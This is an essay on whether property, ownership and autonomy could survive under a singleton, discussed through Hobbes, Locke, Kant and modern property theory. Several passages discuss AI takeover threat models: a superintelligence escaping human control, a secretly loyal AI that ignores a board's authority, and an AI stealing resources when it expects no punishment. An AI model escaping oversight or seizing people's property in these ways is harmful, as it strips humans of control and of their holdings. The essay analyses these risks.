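# Property, contracts and autonomy under a singleton

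## What a singleton is and what it is to own something

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. None has ever existed, but philosophers who study the long-run future discuss the idea because new technology, particularly artificial intelligence, might make one possible. Writers disagree about what would happen to property under a singleton. Some hold that only the singleton would own anything, because everyone else would keep their holdings only as long as it permitted. Others hold that property depends on someone enforcing its rules by force or the credible threat of force, and that owners are least secure where no supreme enforcer exists. Contracts and personal autonomy raise much the same dispute, because a power that can take someone's land can also void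 a lease or forbid a journey.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) gives the agency at the top of a singleton two powers. It can prevent internal or external threats to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples of such features are taxation and territorial allocation. These bring property into the definition, because taxes determine how much of a harvest the grower keeps and territorial allocation determines which authority governs the land.

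A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligence (an artificial mind far more capable than humans in almost every field), provided that no other entity could threaten the superintelligence's existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom also gives an example with no ruler, in which a moral code tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people have adopted the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread until everyone follows it. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate world society towards common goals, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. "Agency" therefore has a loose meaning here. Pablo, who created an entry on the subject in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, writes that humanity need only behave "roughly like a coherent agent".

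The definition specifies how much power there is at the top, but not who holds it or how they use it. A singleton could contain many different people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could choose its goals. It could meddle in everything, or it could be a machine that enforces a few background rules and that its subjects hardly notice. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. *Singleton*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, adds that one might obliterate a civilisation on coming to power. According to Bostrom, all singletons would be able to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. So anyone who predicts what a singleton would do to owners must either say which kind they mean or argue from its power alone.

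Whether a government counts as a singleton also depends on the size of its domain. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within its reach, because they might come to threaten it. The universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. Under a singleton, an owner on Earth would have no foreign court to appeal to unless the singleton tolerated one, and no foreign country to move their goods to.

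### How one might form

One route to a singleton is a sudden technological lead. Bostrom argued that an agency that got far enough ahead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could use its lead to stop others from catching up. Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". The superiority required depends on the period, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be far from enough now. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a party that gained the advantage by building a superintelligence could use it to shut down every other AI programme by force.

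Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the change as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. They warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself end up at the head of the hierarchy. They also report doubts about the route to hierarchy. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead before its holder can use it.

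The slower route is political union. Support for a singleton could build if the problems that only a singleton can solve got worse, and a catastrophe could speed this up. Bostrom pointed out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war.

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He judged it "more likely true than not", mainly because of a historical trend toward larger political units. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and states have now begun to set up international bodies above themselves. Better surveillance, lie detection and communication might extend this trend until a singleton forms, though Bostrom allowed that cryptography could work against singletons that rely on strong central control. Recent history weakens the evidence from this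 trend, because the empires of the last century broke up and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 without acquiring authority to govern them. Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question and gave it no numerical probability.

Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable if its security technology could stop every internal challenge before it began. After an ordinary tyranny falls, the people whose land it took, or their children, sometimes get it back, but owners could not hope for that under a perpetually stable singleton.

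### What the farmer has when she owns a field

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) defines property as the rules that govern access to and control of material resources and other things of value. Under a system of private property, those rules assign particular things to particular people, who then decide what happens to them. An owner does not have to defend her land by herself, because if strangers occupy it, she can call the police, who will evict them at public expense. Legal private ownership is thus already backed by an enforcer.

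A farmer's field is a demanding test case for ownership, because she cannot hide it or carry it abroad, and because nearly every parcel of land on Earth lies inside some state's territory and under its jurisdiction. When we say the field is "hers", we mean several things at once. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated them into four basic relations between the owner and some other party. The table applies these relations to the field, using the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005).

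| Relation | The farmer's position | The other party's position |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty (or privilege) | She has no duty to refrain from ploughing the field | A neighbour has no claim that she refrain |
| Claim | She is entitled to have others keep off | A neighbour has a duty to keep off |
| Power | She can change who has which rights, for example by selling | A neighbour is open to having his rights and duties changed by her acts |
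| Immunity | A neighbour cannot change her rights, for example by selling the field himself | The neighbour lacks the power to do so |

One of these relations can hold without another. Suppose the farmer tells a shepherd that his flock may graze the stubble, but that she may plough it in first. The shepherd then has a liberty to graze but no claim that she leave him anything to graze on. Or suppose the farmer has promised her sister never to sell the land to a certain mining company. If she sells to it anyway, the company becomes the owner, because she has the power to sell even though, in relation to her sister, she has no liberty to use it.

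Most of the argument about singletons depends on immunity. A farmer's claim to her field gives other people a duty to keep off it, and her immunity means they cannot cancel that claim. An immunity always holds against somebody in particular, so she can be immune from her neighbours but exposed to the state, as owners normally are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an owner's immunity may not entirely block the state's power to take property (expropriation). Some constitutions add a partial immunity against the state. Under the Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution, for instance, the government cannot simply annul a landowner's right to sell.

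"Power" has two meanings here. Hohfeld's powers are legal abilities to change rights and duties, while Bostrom's definition of a singleton is about what the agency can in fact do. A thief who harvests the farmer's wheat at night has shown physical power over the crop, but the farmer keeps every claim she had over it and gains a new one for compensation. Whether a singleton also has the legal power to cancel her rights is a separate question, which depends on what the law is and who makes it.

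Hohfeld's scheme gives the parts of a right but not which of them make someone an owner. The standard answer comes from Tony Honoré, an Oxford scholar of Roman law, whose essay *Ownership* (1961) listed eleven features of full ownership in a mature legal system. For the farmer's field, they are roughly as follows. She may possess it exclusively, use it herself, and manage it by deciding who else uses it and how. She takes the income, whether crops or rent. Her right to the capital lets her sell the field, give it away or let it go to ruin. She has security, which Honoré explained as an immunity from expropriation. She can leave the field to her heirs, and her ownership has no expiry date. Two features are burdens: she must not use the field to harm others, and a court may seize it to pay her debts. When a lesser interest in the field ends, such as a tenant's lease, the rights it covered return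 to her.

Honoré did not think that every owner must have all eleven incidents of ownership, but he was strict about security. He accepted that citizens can still be owners if their state expropriates in particular cases, but he thought that a general power to expropriate, even with compensation, would be fatal to ownership as we know it. A singleton with an unrestricted legal power to expropriate would therefore fail his test, however sparingly it used that power.

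Other theorists doubt that ownership is a bundle of separate rights, or accept the bundle but disagree about which right matters most. The usual candidate is the right to exclude. Larissa Katz and Hanoch Dagan put more weight on the owner's authority to set the agenda for a thing, meaning to decide what it is for. If exclusion is the core of ownership, the main question under a singleton is whether the farmer can keep its agents off the field. But if agenda-setting is the core, she might keep everyone out and still be an owner in name only, because the singleton tells her what to plant.

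### Control, law and morality

So far the field has been the farmer's under the law. People also call a thing someone's when that person actually holds it, or ought to have it, so the three senses need separate names. *Effective control* is being able to use a thing and keep others from it, with or without a legal or moral right to do so. *Legal ownership* is being the owner under the rules that a legal system applies. *Moral ownership* is having a claim to a thing that others ought to respect, whether or not any law recognises it. For most farmers in settled countries the three coincide, so one word is usually enough.

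A thief has the first alone. An armed man who drives the farmer out, ploughs the field and shoots at anyone who comes near has effective control of it, and neither law nor morality makes it his. (Law sometimes follows control at a distance: many legal systems give a squatter title after enough years of open occupation.)

An exile may legally own property without controlling it. According to the European Database of Asylum Law's *Loizidou v Turkey* (1996), Titina Loizidou owned land in northern Cyprus before the Turkish occupation, and Turkish troops then refused her access to it. Turkey argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the taking had begun in 1974 and had become irreversible in 1985 under the constitution of the "Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus", according to extracts on the Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *imputation jurisdiction* page. The court refused to give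 that constitution legal effect because only Turkey recognised the republic, and held that Loizidou still owned the land. A later judgment in the same case, which the online law library BAILII publishes, restates the finding that she had "effectively lost all control" over her property.

Loizidou presumably had a moral claim as well as legal ownership. An exile could have legal ownership alone if, for example, a conqueror had evicted the families living on an estate and then given it to the exile's grandfather. The title deeds may be in perfect order while the exile has neither the land nor any good moral claim to it.

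The Cypriot case also shows that legal ownership depends on which legal system is applied. Loizidou owned her land under the law the Strasbourg court applied, but not under the law the local authorities applied. She could get a ruling from Strasbourg because the authority that held her land was not the only authority in the world. Under a singleton, an owner could get such a ruling only if the singleton allowed it.

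Many customary landholders have moral ownership without the other two, because a state has declined to recognise their claims. The Yolngu people of northern Australia went to court over a bauxite mine on the Gove Peninsula, on land they held under their own traditional law. In 1971 a judge ruled that Australian law contained no such title, and the Yolngu could not keep the mining company out. Anyone who thinks they were wronged is crediting them with moral ownership, because under the law as the judge found it they had lost nothing. The High Court of Australia changed the law in 1992, when it held that native title had survived the British Crown's acquisition of sovereignty, and on the ordinary understanding it was recognising a claim that already existed.

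### Two questions about the field

If the farmer lives under a singleton, it could take her field tomorrow and nobody could stop it, even if it has never touched the field. Some writers think this ability alone ends her ownership, because they take owning a thing to mean being able to keep it.

In the sense of effective control, an owner can still keep out neighbours and thieves, perhaps more easily than before, but not the singleton. The singleton's physical ability to take her property does not by itself change her legal ownership. But if the singleton also makes the law, it might give itself the power to cancel her title at any time, and she would then have no immunity against it. If she also has a moral claim, it is hard to see how another party's strength alone could remove it, although philosophers who believe that property begins with the state would deny that she has such a claim.

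Australia's High Court has dealt with a small version of the problem. In a claim by a Yolngu clan over land on the same peninsula, the federal government argued that the Crown had always been able to extinguish native title, so extinguishing it took no property for which the constitution required payment. The court rejected this argument in March 2025, holding that a right the sovereign could end was still property. But the court was applying a constitution that binds the government and that the government obeys, and a singleton may have no such constitution.

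Whether the farmer owns the field doesn't settle what the singleton would do with it. The singleton might tax the harvest and otherwise leave her alone. It might regulate so many decisions about the land that she became, in effect, a steward carrying out its plans. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the land might then be better described as collective property, even if her name stayed on the deed. Or the singleton might want the land for something else. Bostrom's definition doesn't distinguish between these futures, because they differ in the singleton's aims and institutions and not in its strength. The farmer might work the field undisturbed until she died even if, on the strictest view, she owned nothing, or she might lose it despite having undisputed title.

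## Owning as being able to keep: the argument from power

The view that the farmer stops owning her field once a singleton could take it rests on the following argument.

1. To own a thing is to be able to keep others from it.
2. A singleton can take anything from anyone in its domain.
3. So nobody but the singleton owns anything there.
4. So anyone else can own things only where no one has effective worldwide enforcement.

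The claim that a singleton can take anything follows more or less from Bostrom's definition, at least for singletons with a ruler. It is harder to say who would take the field if the singleton were a moral code that everyone follows. The conclusion follows if "others" includes the singleton, but if the word covers only neighbours, thieves and the like, the farmer can own the field even though the singleton is able to take it. The last line also doesn't imply that anyone would have property in a world without a supreme power, since people there would still have to hold off everybody else.

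### Galaxies, boards and Aztec gold

The argument usually comes up in discussions of superintelligence. In one online exchange, a participant asked whether anyone would have enough power to enforce ownership of anything against an AI that could turn all matter within its reach into paperclips. The other said no and gave this as a reason to donate to AI safety research.

Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case at greater length. Lermen attacks the expectation that shares in AI companies will one day buy galaxies. One of his targets is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in which the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can do all work, almost everything will end up with whoever was richest at the time, or their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. Wars and other shocks have broken up fortunes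 in the past, but Trammell and Patel think such shocks could disappear if people use AI to make the world more stable.

Lermen replied that property rights always rest on violence and power, whether the owner's, a state's or some other organisation's. An AI stronger than all of these would have no need to respect what he called "entries in government databases". He imagined the chief executive of an AI company secretly making a superintelligence loyal to himself. Lermen thought this chief executive would not step down if the board pointed out its legal right to remove him, and he expected a superintelligence with its own aims to ignore that right too. He also asked why the Spanish, facing a rich but militarily weaker Aztec civilisation, would not simply have taken its gold.

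The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Dos Capital*, which lists the assumptions that Trammell and Patel left unstated, including that private property claims will hold indefinitely and at any scale. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that relying on human property law against a superintelligence is like writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

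These examples are more convincing as predictions than as an account of what ownership is. In the first, the board still has the legal right to dismiss the chief executive but has lost the means to use it. In the second, people call the Spanish seizure plunder because they think the gold belonged to the Aztecs. The same is true of a thought experiment in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes a city whose laws give most of the property to ordinary mice and require the human residents to obey the choices the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. The page predicts that the humans would end up with almost all the real power, though nobody could say when. That is surely right, but the mice were still the legal owners on the first day.

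Lermen also thinks a superintelligence could get people to sign their property away, and that a benevolent one might not keep today's distribution of wealth. The argument from power does not depend on either claim.

### Ownership as a matter of degree

Some economists define ownership by what a holder can actually do. Yoram Barzel distinguished legal property rights, which the state assigns, from economic property rights. In *The property rights model* (2012), he defined a person's economic rights over a good as the ability, "in expected terms", to consume it directly or through exchange. A person has fewer economic rights over a good that thieves often steal.

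In *Economic Property Rights*, Barzel and Allen (2023) turn this into a probability. They break a thing down into its attributes (for the farmer's field, these might be the soil, the water and the airspace) and list the choices someone could make about each, such as using it, selling it or keeping others out. They then assign each choice a probability that it will take effect. A probability of one is a perfect right, and almost nobody has one. Someone may steal an owner's car, and deer and rabbits may eat a gardener's vegetables. Legal title usually raises the probabilities by bringing in the police and the courts, but on this view it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a right. Lacking a deed makes squatters less secure than legal owners only because they can expect less help from the police.

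If ownership means this, the argument from power no longer works as it stands. The farmer's economic right to her field depends on how likely she is to keep it, so a singleton weakens that right only to the extent that it might take the field. It might even strengthen the right on balance. Suppose that under a weak government, raiders drive out one farmer in twenty each year. A singleton then ends the raids but seizes one farm in a hundred each year. With these invented numbers, the farmer's chance of keeping her field through the year rises from 95% to 99%, so by Barzel's measure she owns more of it than before.

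His theory does show that the farmer would lose some of her power to strengthen her own rights. Owners can normally do this by building fences, hiring guards or lawyers, or moving their goods elsewhere. Barzel and Allen therefore object to economic models that treat the threat of government expropriation as something owners can't affect, like a tax. Under a singleton, that assumption would be nearly true. The farmer could still guard against thieves, but no fence would change the chance that the singleton took her land. She could only try to persuade it, or make the field more useful to it in her hands than in anyone else's.

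The economist Geoffrey Hodgson argues in *Much of the 'Economics of Property Rights' Devalues Property and Legal Rights* (2015) that Barzel's definition leaves out what makes something property. Control of a resource is only possession, he says, and property also requires rights that a legitimate legal authority recognises. He quotes Honoré, who called the distinction between "having a right to" a thing and merely "having" it a major intellectual achievement. Hodgson reserves the word "property" for places with a state and a judiciary, so in his view people had only possession before there was a state. He would therefore reject the suggestion that people can own things only where nobody is supreme.

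Hodgson gives two reasons why the difference between legal ownership and control is more than verbal. First, people obey property law partly because they think it legitimate or morally right, so a theory based only on control and self-interest will give a wrong account of their behavior. Second, legal owners can borrow against what they own. A bank will lend to the farmer on the security of her field because a registry records her title and a court would let the bank sell the land if she defaulted. An armed squatter with equally firm control of the same field could not get that loan. A singleton that kept registries and courts running would preserve this difference, and the field would work as property in all the farmer's dealings with other people.

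The first premise also gives the wrong answer about theft, because it would make an armed man who drove the farmer off her field its new owner. The philosopher David Schmidtz puts the right to exclude at the centre of ownership. If I have no right to forbid you to lend a bicycle to your friend, he writes, I am not its owner in any normal sense. Schmidtz (2018) compares this right to the trunk of a tree, but does not claim that nothing can override it. John Locke also separates having a right from having an ability when he distinguishes what a ruler takes by right from what it takes by power.

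So the first premise is true only of effective control, and the argument does not by itself count against the farmer's legal title or her moral claim.

### The state could take the farm today

A more familiar objection is that the argument would also rule out private ownership under a modern state, which can already overpower any of its citizens. The farmer could not hold her field against an army, or for long against the county police. If owning a thing means being able to keep it from everyone, she owns nothing now, and neither does any other private person in a country with a working government, so a singleton could hardly take ownership away from them.

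Some people accept this and say that private property has always existed by permission of the strong. They can use "own" that way, but then someone who can farm land for fifty years, mortgage it and sell it at the market price "owns nothing". Saying that people would own nothing under a singleton would then not be much of a warning.

Others reply that states, unlike singletons, have to worry about how people will react. A government that tried to seize every farm might lose the next election or a court case. Farmers and investors might leave for rival countries, and officials and soldiers might refuse to carry out the order. Jordan Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that companies, governments and armies all depend on human labour, so an institution fails if its people choose to leave. Automation would remove this check and could leave power with the leaders alone. Trammell and Patel note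 that a state with an obedient robotic army might suppress revolutions without popular support.

Commenters on Lermen's post debated how effective these checks would be. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea that wealth might survive the arrival of superintelligence. He argued that a company head who wanted to use the company's AI for private ends would need help from the staff who train it, and that several such teams at OpenAI had already quit, criticised their chief executive and founded competitors. Another participant answered that Stalin had taken over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to the right posts. Alexander also quoted *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, in which people with the right investments become trillionaires but always rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". The trillionaires would be quite helpless if that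 circle ever turned on them.

A simple game shows that the threat of punishment can protect property even from someone able to steal it. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models an AI that cares nothing for humans and wants human-owned zinc to make paperclips. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. It does best by stealing without being punished, less well by buying, and worst by stealing and being punished. After a theft, the humans punish the AI only if that leaves them better off than letting the theft stand. The AI anticipates their choice, so it buys the zinc if it expects to be punished for stealing and steals it otherwise.

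The reply about checks therefore draws a real distinction between checked and unchecked power, but many singletons would be checked. Bostrom's democratic world republic, for instance, could have elections, courts and officials with consciences, and voters could replace its government without threatening the republic's own supremacy. The only check that every singleton lacks is a rival. A small dictatorship whose ruler answers to nobody would fail the test even without worldwide reach, although its subjects might be able to escape across the border.

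Another suggestion is that people could own things where no one is supreme, and history offers some support for it. Barzel's *Economic Analysis of Property Rights* cites the California gold rush as a case in which people had to define property rights afresh under anarchy, and the miners did divide the goldfields into claims that they enforced among themselves. *Celestial Anarchy*, a paper on commerce in outer space, argues that private enforcement could work there too, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from extending their territory to other worlds. But these owners had, or would have, effective control only against rivals they could deter. A miner with a good claim but no allies was in much the same position toward the rest of the camp as the farmer is toward a singleton.

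### From "can take" to "will take"

A power that can take a thing at any time may still be unlikely to take it. Suppose that each year the singleton seizes the farmer's field with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier years. Her chance of still having it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 1% gives her a 37% chance of keeping it for a century, and a yearly risk of one in a million gives her the same chance of keeping it for a million years.

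| Yearly risk of seizure | Chance of keeping the field for 10 years | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | almost none | almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% | almost none |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

The singleton has the same power in every row, so "it can take the field" is true in all of them. The farmer's prospects also depend on what she wants the field for. At a yearly risk of 1%, she can be fairly sure of this autumn's harvest but not of leaving the land to her great-grandchildren. A buyer who discounts future income at 4% a year would pay 25 years' rent for land that was certain to stay in private hands, and a little under 20 years' rent if the yearly risk of seizure were 1%. That is about a fifth less, and people would still trade the land. At a yearly risk of one in a million, the price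 would hardly change, so nobody could tell from land prices whether titles were likely to last a million years.

Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to our own, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a claim to it would have to last at least that many years before anyone could take it up. If the risk of losing the claim were one in a million each year, it would have about an 8% chance of lasting that long. For a 90% chance of keeping something for a billion years, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in nine billion. Distance also makes such claims hard to police. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years.

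A singleton with unlimited time will eventually take everything if the yearly risk of seizure, however small, never falls below some fixed level above zero. But if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the farmer and her heirs have about a 98% chance of never losing the field. Or the risk might depend almost entirely on what kind of singleton comes to power. If there is a 30% chance that it will seize all land in its first year and a 70% chance that it will never seize any, the chance of keeping the field is 70% whether the period is ten years or ten million. If a singleton might be perpetually stable, as Bostrom suggests, this last pattern is more plausible for it than for human dynasties, whose heirs differ from their parents. Such stability would also support Trammell and Patel's argument, since a stable singleton that respected property could end the shocks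 that used to break up fortunes.

Nobody has good evidence for any particular value of the yearly risk under a singleton, and the risk may differ between owners. Mowshowitz observes that groups with great wealth and little power have often had their property expropriated. A galaxy is also worth more than a field, which gives others more reason to seize it.

Guive Assadi, however, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that expropriation can be unattractive even when it would be easy, because once it becomes normal, everyone fears being next. That reason would not restrain a singleton, which by definition has nobody to fear. Thompson's model gives more reason for hope, because the very worst outcome requires three conditions: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot flee to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. A singleton without internal checks would automatically meet the first two.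 Whether it met the third would depend on what it wanted and how far ahead it looked.

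## Whether ownership must hold against the ruler: Hobbes, Locke and Kant

A low risk of seizure would let the farmer plan her harvests, but it would not show whether a ruler who took her field had any right to it. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that property comes from the sovereign and gives no protection against him. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people have no property in what a ruler may rightfully take whenever he likes. Immanuel Kant argued in *The Science of Right* (1797) that ownership remains provisional until a public authority backs it, and that only an authority over all humanity could settle it completely.

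### Hobbes: property against everyone except the sovereign

Hobbes began with people who have no government and must rely on their own strength. He thought nobody in that condition would farm, because nobody could count on eating what they grew. Without a common power there is no law, and without law there is no injustice. There is also "no mine and thine distinct" (chapter 13), since each man has only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it. In the argument from power, owning a thing means being able to keep others from it. Hobbes thought that people with only that ability owned nothing.

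In Hobbes's account, each person gives up the natural right to take anything, provided the others do too, and authorises one man or assembly to act for all of them. The sovereign then decides by law who gets which land, following his own judgement of equity and the common good. In chapter 24 of Leviathan, Hobbes cited the Norman Conquest, after which the English held their estates because William the Conqueror let them. He concluded that a subject's property in land is a right to exclude every other subject from using it, but not to exclude the sovereign.

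Hobbes had a practical reason for this exception. In chapter 29 he listed beliefs that destroy states, including the belief that private owners may keep the sovereign away from their goods. A sovereign who could not use his subjects' wealth could not defend them from foreign armies or from one another, and the farmer's title would then hold against nobody. If subjects hold this belief when war approaches, the treasury stays empty. The ruler uses legal tricks to extract small sums, and when these fall short he must take the money by force or perish. Hobbes also thought a government could not live off a fixed estate of its own, because its expenses depend on accidents and on "the appetites of their neighbours".

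Hobbes gave the ruler an unlimited claim on private wealth in large part because of the cost of war. A singleton would have no neighbours strong enough to threaten it. It would still have to pay for courts and police, and Hobbes also worried about rulers who are careless with money. But by his own reasoning, a singleton would probably have less need than a seventeenth-century king to limit its subjects' property rights.

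Hobbes held that a monarch who hands out land to satisfy his passions, against his own conscience, breaks a trust and the law of nature. But his subjects may not accuse him of injustice, because they authorised everything he does. Anyone who complains of the sovereign's act is complaining of his own, and nobody can do himself an injustice. A conqueror gains the same rights over people who submit to him in exchange for their lives. On this view, if the farmer had submitted to a singleton that took power by force, it could take her field out of greed without doing her an injustice.

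The weakest step in Hobbes's account is the claim that the sovereign cannot wrong his subjects because they have authorised his actions. A landowner who hires a manager authorises him to act for her, but she can still complain if he sells the herd and keeps the money. Hobbes would answer that any limit on the sovereign needs a judge to apply it, and the judge would then be the real sovereign. That may explain why nobody could safely enforce a limit, but it does not show that a ruler can exceed one without wronging anyone.

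### Locke: what a ruler may take by right

Locke accepted that owners need an enforcer. He thought people have property before they have a government, but without one, the law that protects it is unwritten, everyone judges their own case, and a man in the right usually has only "his own single strength" to defend it (§136). People set up a government to get published laws, recognised judges and the combined force of society. Locke disagreed with Hobbes about how much authority they hand over in return.

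Locke argued in §135 that a legislature has only the power its members gave it, and that nobody can give away power they never had. No individual has a right to take another man's property at will, so the legislature cannot have received one. Hobbes would reject the premise, because he thought everyone in the state of nature has a right to everything. Their disagreement about rulers therefore comes from a disagreement about whether people could wrong each other by taking things before there was any government.

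Locke also argued that nobody would knowingly accept unlimited rule in exchange for protection (§137). A man exposed to the arbitrary power of one commander of 100,000 men, he wrote, is much worse off than one exposed to that of 100,000 separate men. Nothing ensures that the commander's will is better than theirs, and his force is 100,000 times greater. Without a government the man could defend himself on equal terms, but now he has disarmed himself and armed the ruler. The commander is not always the greater risk. If many of the 100,000 were thieves and the commander seldom took anything, the farmer would keep more under the commander. But she would have no defence if he changed his mind, and Locke thought no sensible person would agree to that.

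In §138, Locke wrote that he has "truly no property" in a thing if somebody else can "by right" take it whenever that person likes. This doesn't support the argument from power, because the words "by right" limit the claim to takers who have the authority to do so. Hobbes thought that sovereigns have this authority and that their subjects still have property. Locke thought it obvious that people in society have property, and concluded that no ruler has this authority. Neither inferred anything about ownership from the ruler's strength alone.

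Later in the same section, though, Locke wrote that a man's property is "not at all secure", even under fair laws between subjects, if the person who commands them has power to take whatever part of it he pleases. He was predicting how rulers would behave. He saw little danger from legislators who sit for a time and then live under the laws they made, but more from absolute monarchs and permanent assemblies, which come to think they have interests of their own and enrich themselves at the people's expense. An elected world legislature would be the safer kind of government, and a superintelligence that ruled permanently would be the more dangerous kind. But the farmer can still own property that is insecure, so this passage does not show that a ruler's power alone ends ownership.

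Locke uses the army to illustrate the limits of absolute power (§139). A sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but may not order him to hand over a penny. A general may hang the soldier for disobedience but may not take "one farthing" of his estate. Officers need absolute obedience to preserve the army and the commonwealth, and the soldier's money has nothing to do with that purpose. Hobbes sets nearly opposite limits. He holds that no agreement can oblige a man not to resist someone who comes to kill him, but that the man has no property rights against the sovereign.

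The army example shows that authority over someone's life need not include authority over their goods. It is less reassuring in practice, because the government above a general can punish him for robbing his soldiers, while a singleton has nobody above it.

Locke also thinks it matters how a ruler came to power. He says that no edict has the force of law, "by what power soever backed", without the approval of the legislature that the public chose (§134). If a company or a machine took control of the world through a technological lead, Locke would deny that its decree cancelling the farmer's title was a law, while Hobbes would accept the decree once she had submitted.

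### Taxes and compulsory purchase

In Hohfeld's terms, Hobbes and Locke disagree about immunity. Hobbes's farmer has claims against her neighbours, and they have no power to change her rights. But she has neither a claim nor an immunity against the sovereign, so he may walk onto her field or give it to someone else. Locke's farmer is immune from the ruler too, but Locke accepted taxes, so her immunity can't be complete. A complete immunity would stop any government from taxing her or building a road across her land.

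Locke wrote in §140 that everyone who enjoys a government's protection should pay a share of its cost, but only with "his own consent". By this he meant the consent of the majority, given directly or through representatives. Suppose a parliament votes to take a tenth of every harvest, and one farmer's representative votes against it. On Locke's view, the farmer has still consented. This protects her from a king who taxes on his own authority but not from a majority of her fellow citizens, and it is odd to call their vote her consent.

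Locke's other limits do more to protect her. The law must apply the same rule to "the favourite at court, and the country man at plough" (§142), and the legislature may never set out to impoverish its subjects (§135). These limits allow a tax of a tenth on every farm, but they rule out a tax on her farm alone, even if the majority votes for it.

Compulsory purchase is a harder case. The state makes an owner sell, usually for a public project such as a road, at a price set by an official or a court. Suppose the farmer's land would fetch £300,000 on the market but she would not willingly sell for less than £400,000. If the state seizes it and pays nothing, she loses £400,000 by her own reckoning. If it pays the market price, she loses £100,000. So she has no immunity against losing the land, but she has a claim to most of its value to her.

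Locke did not discuss forced sales in these sections. Taken literally, his ban on taking property without the owner's consent would rule them out. But if a majority can consent to an annual tax on the farmer's behalf, it could presumably also consent to the purchase of a strip of the farmer's land for a road. Hobbes's sovereign could take the strip and decide according to his own conscience whether to pay for it.

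So even Locke's demanding view gives the farmer only partial immunity. It protects her from a ruler who takes things at pleasure, but not from a legislature that takes them under general rules and for a public purpose. Honoré similarly accepted particular expropriations but not a general power to expropriate. A singleton could tax the whole world and force the occasional sale without abolishing ownership in this sense, but it would abolish ownership if it gave itself the legal authority to take anything at any time. Hobbes would say that the farmer still owned her field, because she could fence it, sell it and sue her neighbours over it. The disagreement is partly about the word "property", but Locke's view also lets the farmer accuse the ruler of robbing her, which Hobbes's does not.

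### Kant: provisional until everyone is included

Kant found any claim to own land puzzling. When the farmer declares that a field is hers, she gives everyone else a new duty to keep off it. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) asks more generally how one person can change what others are bound to do, if everyone is entitled to be independent of everyone else's choices. He calls this the basic question of political authority, and it arises for owners as well as for rulers.

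Kant answered in §8 that the farmer cannot do it alone, because imposing her single will on everyone as law would violate their freedom. She also does not have to respect other people's holdings without a guarantee that they will respect hers. Only a collective will backed by power can bind everyone and provide that guarantee, and Kant called the condition of living under one the civil state. The problem would remain even if all her neighbours were honest, because two honest people can disagree about a boundary when neither has authority over the other.

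Before there is a civil state, she can own the field provisionally (§9). She holds it in the expectation that public law will confirm her title. She may use force against people who disturb her and refuse to live under common laws with her, and she may compel anyone who disputes her title to join her under such laws. Kant insisted that provisional acquisition "is real acquisition" (§15). A state guarantees to people what is theirs, he reasoned, so something must be theirs before it does so. Once a civil state exists, ownership can become conclusive. (The older English translation has "provisory" and "peremptory" for "provisional" and "conclusive".)

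Provisional ownership does depend partly on strength. Kant wrote that a person may take possession of as much land as he can defend, as if the soil were telling him, "If you cannot protect me, neither can you command me." For the same reason, he thought a country's coastal waters reached as far as its cannon could fire. By this rule, nobody today could acquire the Andromeda galaxy, even provisionally. But Kant also held that a field can be mine while I am somewhere else, so he did not reduce possession to physical control.

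A national legislature can speak for its own citizens, but a title to land is supposed to bind everyone, including foreigners who had no say in it. Kant therefore held that acquisition remains provisional until the social contract includes the whole human race (§15). States, too, hold their territory only provisionally until they form a universal union (§61). He connected this with the shape of the Earth, because people on a globe cannot avoid one another, whereas on an infinite plain they could have scattered until they never met (§13). Settlers in galaxies too far apart to affect each other would be more like the people on the plain.

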